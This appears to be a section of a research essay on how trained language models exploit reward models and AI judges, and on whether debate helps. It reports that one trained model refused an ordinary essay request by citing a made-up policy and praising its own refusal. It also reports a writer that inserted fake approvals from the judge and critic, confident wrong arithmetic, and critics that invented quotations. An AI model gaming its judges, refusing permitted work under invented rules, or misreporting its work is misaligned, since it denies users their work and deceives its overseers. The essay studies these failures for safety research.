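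*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between random and optimised tokens in some, but not all, of the process reward models it tested. These models score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. The researchers used gradients to find tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, adding 100 such tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same tokens raised scores on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Random tokens left the scores low.

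A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family was much harder to fool, and its score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. On a third model, based on Qwen, the search lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44. That model is designed to find the first mistake in a solution, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. They suggest that raising one step's score lowered others. A failed search is weak evidence of safety, but these results suggest that how a reward model scores text affects how easily an attacker can exploit it.

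The tokens that fooled the smallest model were also less strange than Zhang and colleagues' strings. They were typically formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which appear in many real solutions.

### What keeps a writer close to ordinary language

When developers train a model against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook updated in September 2026, describes the most common version, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The model is trained to maximise

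$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model, respectively, write that response. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the trained model's responses. The second average is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the trained model often writes things that the original would almost never write.

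Suppose a model learns to give one fixed response of 100 tokens to a request. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the original model gave to that response. Suppose also that the original model gave each token a probability of one in three for a good answer and one in 20,000 for gibberish. The rewards in the table are Zhang and colleagues' rounded averages for GPT-5 answers and conversion B's gibberish. The other figures follow from the invented probabilities above.

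| | Good answer | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 17.5 | 43.8 |
| KL divergence | 110 | 990 |
| Reward minus penalty, β = 0.1 | 6.5 | −55.2 |
| Reward minus penalty, β = 0.01 | 16.4 | 33.9 |

The stronger penalty far outweighs the gibberish's reward, but under the weaker one the gibberish is still the better choice, so the protection depends on $\beta$. The figures for real strings would also differ. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish is very repetitive, and a language model soon assigns high probability to repeated text, so the later tokens might add less to the divergence than they do here.

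Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that scored well with the reward model Starling 7B. The highest-scoring sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-Chat. If a model wrote that sequence in 1% of its responses and otherwise behaved like Llama 2-Chat, its divergence from Llama 2-Chat would be about 13, while its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Even with $\beta$ at 0.01, the divergence penalty would be more than six times the reward gain.

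Even without a penalty, training would struggle to reach the gibberish because the original model is so unlikely to write it. In the invented example, the probability is about one in $10^{430}$, so training would have no realistic chance to reward the gibberish directly. A debater that starts out as an ordinary language model would face the same obstacle.

Zhang and colleagues removed both obstacles by using no KL penalty and converting everything the writer produced into nonsense. The conversion is the more artificial change. According to Lambert, most training on human preferences still used a KL penalty in 2026, but many developers of reasoning models had dropped it because their runs were longer and their rewards were harder to exploit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with ordinary reward models, training with the penalty gave much better results than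 training without it. The paper's own reward model, trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, worked better without the penalty.

A KL penalty can also fail in theory. Suppose that once in a million responses, the original model writes something useless that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1,000. A model that wrote this once in a hundred responses would gain about 10 points of average reward, but its divergence from the original would be only about 0.08, because it would behave normally the other 99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence and be no more useful than before.

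They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of typical responses from Llama 2-Chat roughly followed a bell curve, although Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They acknowledged that a stronger search might find more extreme scores. Zhang and colleagues did find extreme scores on a different reward model, but the theorem concerns how often the original model would write such text, so strings that an ordinary model almost never writes do not create this problem.

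### A search that stayed within natural language

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find a reward model's mistakes without converting its output. The difficulty with such a search is telling a mistake from a good answer, since both receive high scores. Having people check every response would be expensive, so they looked for disagreement with a second reward model. If $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ is the score from the other model, the writer's reward was

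$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

as long as $R_1$ stayed above the average score of ordinary responses to the same request. Below that level, the writer received a heavy penalty. Setting $\lambda$ above 1 made a low score from the second model count for more than an even higher score from the first. The search therefore favoured responses that the target rated as better than average and the other model rated as very poor.

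Disagreement was a good sign of error only when it was large. In a test where a third, larger reward model stood in for true quality, disagreement had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 with the quality of responses that the search produced. The full method succeeded on 93% of requests in this test, under a strict definition of success, but on only 16% when the reward gave the two scores equal weight and on none when it left out the minimum score.

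Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attack's response above an ordinary one but human annotators preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, they trained language models to write responses using only the reward model's score, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Reward model | Success of the disagreement search | Success of prolonged ordinary training | Flaw that the search found |
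|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | High scores for repeating the request |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | High scores for text without punctuation |

Each figure comes from only 50 responses, but the gap between the two methods is large. Language models used as judges sometimes gave very different results. For the 70-billion-parameter target, Llama 405B counted 24% of the attacks as successful, while DeepSeek-R1 counted 71%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool such judges.

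These flaws are much closer to ordinary writing than Zhang and colleagues' strings. A person can read a response without punctuation, and a model could easily repeat a request by accident. The gibberish inside long text is the most surprising result, because the writer reached it without any conversion. However, the search rewarded disagreement between reward models, which pushes a writer towards text unlike the reward models' training data. Prolonged ordinary training, without this push, succeeded much less often. In the test with a stand-in for true quality, it often produced good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

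The flaws also differed between reward models. The attacks transferred weakly between some models and not at all between the two Nemotron models, so they seem to exploit weaknesses specific to each model more than weaknesses that all reward models share. None of the three flaws involves a misleading argument. A response that repeats the question offers no reasons, and missing punctuation does not make a claim more convincing.

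### Retraining on the mistakes

Bukharin and colleagues used the successful attacks to improve reward models they trained themselves. They paired each attack with an ordinary response to the same request, marked the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data. They trained a new reward model from scratch, searched it for new mistakes and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

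They then trained language models against the repaired reward models. Quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model before it started to fall, though its peak was only slightly higher. Accuracy on the original RewardBench, the easier predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a benchmark of ordinary responses would hardly have shown the improvement. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

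The whole process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Tamber and colleagues point out that it is also unclear whether the repaired models resist standard attacks such as token swaps. They trained reward models against several kinds of attack at once, and models later trained on the scores from these reward models exploited them less and gave better answers. Neither team tested its repaired models on converted gibberish like Zhang and colleagues'.

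Another limit of relying on disagreement is that the search misses responses that both reward models overrate. Two models trained on similar human preferences could easily both overrate confident, well-written answers that are wrong.

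## What answer-writers and debaters learn when trained against a judge

The writer that Zhang and colleagues trained produced gibberish because a fixed rule scrambled every word it wrote. A writer whose words reach the judge unscrambled can also find the judge's weaknesses, but with very different texts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained language models on a judge's scores, and one of them learned to refuse requests and then praise its own refusals.

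### Refusals that earn high marks

Liu and colleagues studied tasks with no answer key, such as essays and advice. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, imitating gpt-oss-120b. The small judges then supplied the reward for training three other language models, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results.

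Writers trained against judges that printed only a score eventually received nearly full marks from their own judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge only delayed this decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either.

With the reasoning judges, the grades from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. But when the researchers read about 100 answers from the best-scoring writer, which they had built from Llama-3.1-8B, they found the same trick in all of them.

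One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to become successful. The model replied that "platform policy" did not allow it to write this. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note that the response had correctly refused, given a clear reason and offered alternatives. Finally, it made up a policy that banned essays, personal development plans and texts of 350 words.

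Liu and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions to warn against this pattern, but it still fooled gpt-oss-120b. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge they used for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares each answer with another model's. The small Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on a set of harder requests. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests. It restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements.

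These texts pass the test for a coherent exploit because a reader can follow them and the judge gives them a high mark when they deserve a low one. They also work on almost any request, much like a trigger with a blank to fill in. However, the false refusal contains nothing about habits or success. It misleads the judge about the grading rules, and the person who asked for the essay would immediately see that it was useless.

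A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers again poorly predicted what happened in training. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 means perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Grades that gpt-oss-120b gave the trained writers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| The same, with a marking guide for each request | 89.7 | Fell |
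| 8 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose, with the false refusals |

Training against the judge with the lowest agreement produced the writer that gpt-oss-120b rated highest. A likely reason is that a judge trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so an exploit found against the judge also works on gpt-oss-120b. This does not explain why the exploit also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training.

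### Wrong sums, neatly laid out

A writer can also fool a judge with a wrong answer to the question asked. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the language model Qwen3-4B write several answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, then judge them without a reference answer. Training made the model more likely to produce the answers it had accepted and less likely to produce those it had rejected. Zhou also made the model answer in a short fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to assess.

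After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share of answers that were correct stayed at about 20%. In the one run for which Zhou gives a breakdown, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%.

The wrong answers that won were shorter on average than those the judge had accepted before training. They had a clean structure but bad arithmetic. An invented example is "12 boxes of 8 pencils is 98 pencils. Giving away 15 leaves 83." Each step leads to the next, but 12 times 8 is 96, not 98.

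Such an answer is an argument, since it gives reasons for its conclusion, and a model learned to produce it through ordinary training. This makes it much stronger evidence for the reachability claim than an empty "Solution" or a stray "{". But anyone who redid the multiplication would find the mistake, and the judge could detect it too, since it solved 93% of these problems on its own.

The judge was evidently able to detect wrong answers but often didn't. When Zhou instructed it to recompute the answer and reject anything uncertain, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was visible throughout. Zhou calls the problem anchoring, because seeing a proposed answer draws the judge towards it.

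Zhou then repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer and accepted that answer only if it matched its own. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem, so it helps least when the writer can solve problems that the judge can't. On a set of programming problems, the smallest judge did slightly worse when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

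The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

The flaws that Bukharin and colleagues found in reward models, such as giving higher scores to text without punctuation, transferred weakly or not at all to other models. Many more judges seem to give higher scores to neatly presented working, so adding more judges gives less protection than one might hope.

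The size of the effect depends on how often the writer is wrong, because a judge can wrongly accept only incorrect answers. When Qwen3-4B reasoned at length and solved 84% of the problems, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 percentage points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. The effect also depends on chance. When Zhou repeated the training five times with a Gemma model, acceptance rose clearly in three runs and not at all in the other two.

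A follow-up, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), found the same pattern across 12 combinations of writer and judge. Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where it was recorded, and accuracy never improved by more than 4 points. Within a model family, larger judges were fooled less. The judges' errors don't fully explain the flat accuracy, since one writer gained only about 2 points even when its reward came from the true answers.

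### A writer, a critic and a frozen judge

Zhou's writer had no opponent to point out that 12 times 8 is not 98. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent helps. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on an AI judge's verdicts. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose parameters stayed fixed.

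The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Each had a known answer, which the researchers used to measure progress but not to compute the reward. The judge could solve about two thirds of the questions itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, a writer called Alice solved the problem and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic called Bob saw Alice's solution and replied before the judge decided. One model played both parts, with different instructions. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six of them favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Both players could reason privately first, but Bob's visible reply was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending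 on the run.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here the judge accepts $a$ right answers and $c$ wrong ones, and rejects $b$ right answers and $d$ wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0.

The simpler measure, the share of correct verdicts, would hide the problem. Suppose, for example, that 700 of 1,000 answers are right.

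| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the writer exploits it | 630 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 84% | 0.61 |
| After the writer exploits it | 693 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 72% | 0.22 |

The exploited judge still gives the correct verdict 72% of the time, but a judge that accepted every answer would be correct 70% of the time. The exploited judge's MCC fell from 0.61 to 0.22, which means its verdicts now depend only weakly on whether an answer is right.

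### The writer that spoke for the judge

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Her accuracy on new questions peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

Alice learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language, took shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed.

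One of her late answers is to a problem about a boss who puts nine numbered letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possibilities, and that letter 9 then arrives and goes first. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are therefore $k+2$ possible orders and not one, so the total is

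$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

After her solution, Alice added that Bob could find no flaws, though this version of the game had no Bob, and that the judge would find the logic clean. The judge accepted 128. Its summary put letter 9 last, where Alice had put it first, and the judge didn't notice the difference.

This answer combines a misleading argument with a trick. A person in a hurry might also make the mistaken assumption about letter 9, but the imaginary verdicts would persuade hardly anyone. One transcript isn't enough to tell which of the two fooled the judge. Having the judge assess the same solution without the added comments would help to show which one did.

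Alice's habits also carried over easily to new questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model with the true answers as the reward, its reward was much higher on the training questions than on new ones. The gap was far smaller when they used the judge's verdicts instead. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. The tactic of claiming the judge's approval resembles a universal trigger in that it carries over to new questions, though it uses ordinary sentences and the writer found it without access to the judge's gradients.

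The writer exploited the judge faster than in the baseline when the judge had to pick the better of two solutions. Raina and colleagues had found that comparing answers protected a judge against a few added words, but that protection doesn't seem to extend to a writer that can change its whole answer.

### What changed when a critic could reply

With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near it as training continued. Training on the true answers gave 77.3% accuracy, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that figure. Alice did not take up the impersonations, though she still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

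The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points because, in real use, a developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and could easily train for too long.

Bob's best replies found real mistakes. One problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and Alice's answer depended on a sum that no three positive numbers could produce. Bob explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against her. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study of debates on code and logic, debate helps mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, and most of the benefit comes from the critic's first message.

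The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower than the other version, and only half of each batch trained Alice, so slower learning could account for part of the delay before the judge's performance declined. But preliminary runs in which a fixed model played Bob did no better than the baseline, which suggests that training the critic mattered.

In another experiment, the researchers told Alice to deceive the judge by hiding a subtle mistake in an otherwise rigorous solution. At first she complied clumsily, and in one answer she remarked that she was supposed to get it wrong. Later in training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, apparently because this was an easier way to win. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change than one that was merely told to.

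### Critics that shout and misquote

The judge remained reliable only because Bob's replies were short. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every question, because the judge tended to favour longer replies. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

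Even within the limits, Bob used bold type and capital letters and claimed that Alice's solution had an "irrefutable" flaw. He also objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In most runs he was instructed to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded, because he was rewarded only when the judge ruled against Alice.

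Bob behaved worse before a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues made the judge answer in fewer than fifty words with no private reasoning, so it could hardly solve a problem on its own. Bob then made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. It could have caught the invented quotations by checking them against Alice's solution, which it could see.

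Giving Alice an extra turn to respond helped a good deal. The weakened judge's MCC stayed higher, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy in debates before the ordinary judge. But her responses also relied on capital letters and accusations.

Teaching a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was harder. Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic, Bob, for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Bob improved slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when that was its only task. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind.

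Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because after training a developer keeps only Alice's first answer. Bob's job is to attack that answer as hard as he can, just as a defence lawyer argues the case even if the client is guilty. On this view, a false critique does harm only if it teaches Alice something bad. They admit that such aggressive attacks don't inspire confidence, and that a word limit may also keep out serious objections that take longer to explain.

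In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges answered reading comprehension questions more accurately after hearing debaters trained to win. Training a single model to persuade, without an opponent, did not improve their accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, with less reassuring results. The writer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a version where the critic spoke last, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in its final turn, when the writer could not reply.

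The writer improved even though the judge got worse. A harsh judge can still be useful for training if it is slightly more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, because training reinforces the answers that do better than the rest. Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems partly explains why their results differ from those of Wells and colleagues, whose model could already solve most of its problems before training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

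### Choosing the best of many debates

Training debaters is expensive, so Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, simulated it by selecting from many samples. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 responses to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was right. In place of training the writer, they picked the solutions that the judge rated most likely to be right, and in place of training the critic, they picked the most damaging critiques.

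The amount of selection is adjustable. If the writer draws $n$ of its $N$ solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score, the solution ranked $r$-th from the bottom wins with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The top solution of 50 therefore has a 2% chance of being picked with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. The researchers changed $n$ separately for each player to see what happens when only one of them improves.

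The experiment covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting the answers the judge preferred made the writer win more often but be right less often, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing, so a critic that had only received instructions did about as well as one whose critiques were selected this way.

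This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a fixed critic was not enough. One possible reason is that selection only picks among answers the model already writes to each problem, so it can't develop a habit such as claiming the judge's approval in every answer. The writer may then not need an opponent that learns to counter such tricks. The study also used few problems, so it may have missed an effect.

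A judge's verdict can depend only loosely on the reasons it receives, as one winning critique shows. A program was meant to compute the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, but its formula was wrong. When a critique found no case where the program failed, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The winning critique tried a centre with two neighbours and claimed that the right answer was 4 where the program gave 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

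The program does fail on this network, but the critic's answer is also wrong. The first step always reaches one neighbour, and reaching the other takes 4 more steps on average, for a total of 5. The judge reached the right verdict because of a miscalculation. If the formula had given the correct answer of 5, the same critique would have been just as confident and completely wrong.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

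On another programming problem, even the strongest critique failed to find a case where the faulty program gave a wrong result. It named a plausible weakness, a search method that can skip the cheapest option, but the program was right in every case the critique worked through. A judge who followed every calculation perfectly would still have seen no proof of an error.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes a more serious version of this difficulty in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

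A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is the product of smaller numbers, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors other than itself, because it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these two statements must be false, but an honest debater who always knew which one to attack, whatever X was, could find the factors.

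The debaters can keep dividing the range. After 20 rounds of division there are about a million ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor. If the debate follows one range chosen at random until it is small enough to check, the judge will almost certainly find, correctly, that it contains no factor, and the false claim will survive.

An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to the judge. Suppose the honest debater presents a long proof that the number does have smaller factors. The opponent can also claim that it contains a mistake somewhere, and the judge can check a few steps and find them all sound. Barnes and Christiano concede that this example is too easy, because the honest debater could explain why checking such a proof is much simpler than finding the factors. They found no comparable explanation for the arguments about physics.

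They also describe how to construct such an argument. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the conclusion is right and has about an even chance of being true if the conclusion is wrong, then repeats this many times. With ten independent claims, the chance that all of them are true when the conclusion is wrong is about one in a thousand. So if the conclusion is wrong, the argument almost certainly contains a false claim, but the debater doesn't know which one.

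A judge that accepts "12 times 8 is 98", an invented quotation or a made-up policy has misjudged something in plain view, and a more careful judge would not. An obfuscated argument can mislead a judge even if it assesses every step it sees correctly. A better judge is then little help, and the remedy has to be checking far more steps or changing what counts as an acceptable argument.

None of the training and selection studies described here reports an obfuscated argument, though Barnes and Christiano observed them in debates between people. The mistakes in the published examples, such as the assumption about letter 9, are easy to state once someone has found them. Obfuscation is also unlikely in competition problems with short solutions, because a capable critic can check the whole solution. Its absence from these experiments is therefore weak evidence that it would be absent from long arguments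 on questions that nobody can check.

Theorists have looked for rules of debate that would stop obfuscated arguments from winning. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) considers a program that fails in a way neither debater can identify. Under its rules, the critic can give low probabilities to the claims that support the program without finding the fault. The program's author can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. In return, an honest author must present a stable argument, one that small errors in the supporting claims would not overturn.

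*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this requirement with a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and a debater says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are misdescribed. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a 26% chance of catching a misdescribed paper, and checking ten independently raises this to 95%.

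If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could change the outcome, and each random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Li, Xun and colleagues propose rules under which the opponent wins by showing that the argument is this sensitive to a single error. They prove that honesty is then the best strategy for both sides.

Some honest arguments also become unacceptable. A long proof is as sensitive as an argument can be, since one wrong step breaks it, so its author would have to support the result in a less sensitive way. The proof of honesty also assumes that the judge answers the final, simplest questions correctly. A judge that believes an invented quotation would violate that assumption, even if the rest of the argument were stable.
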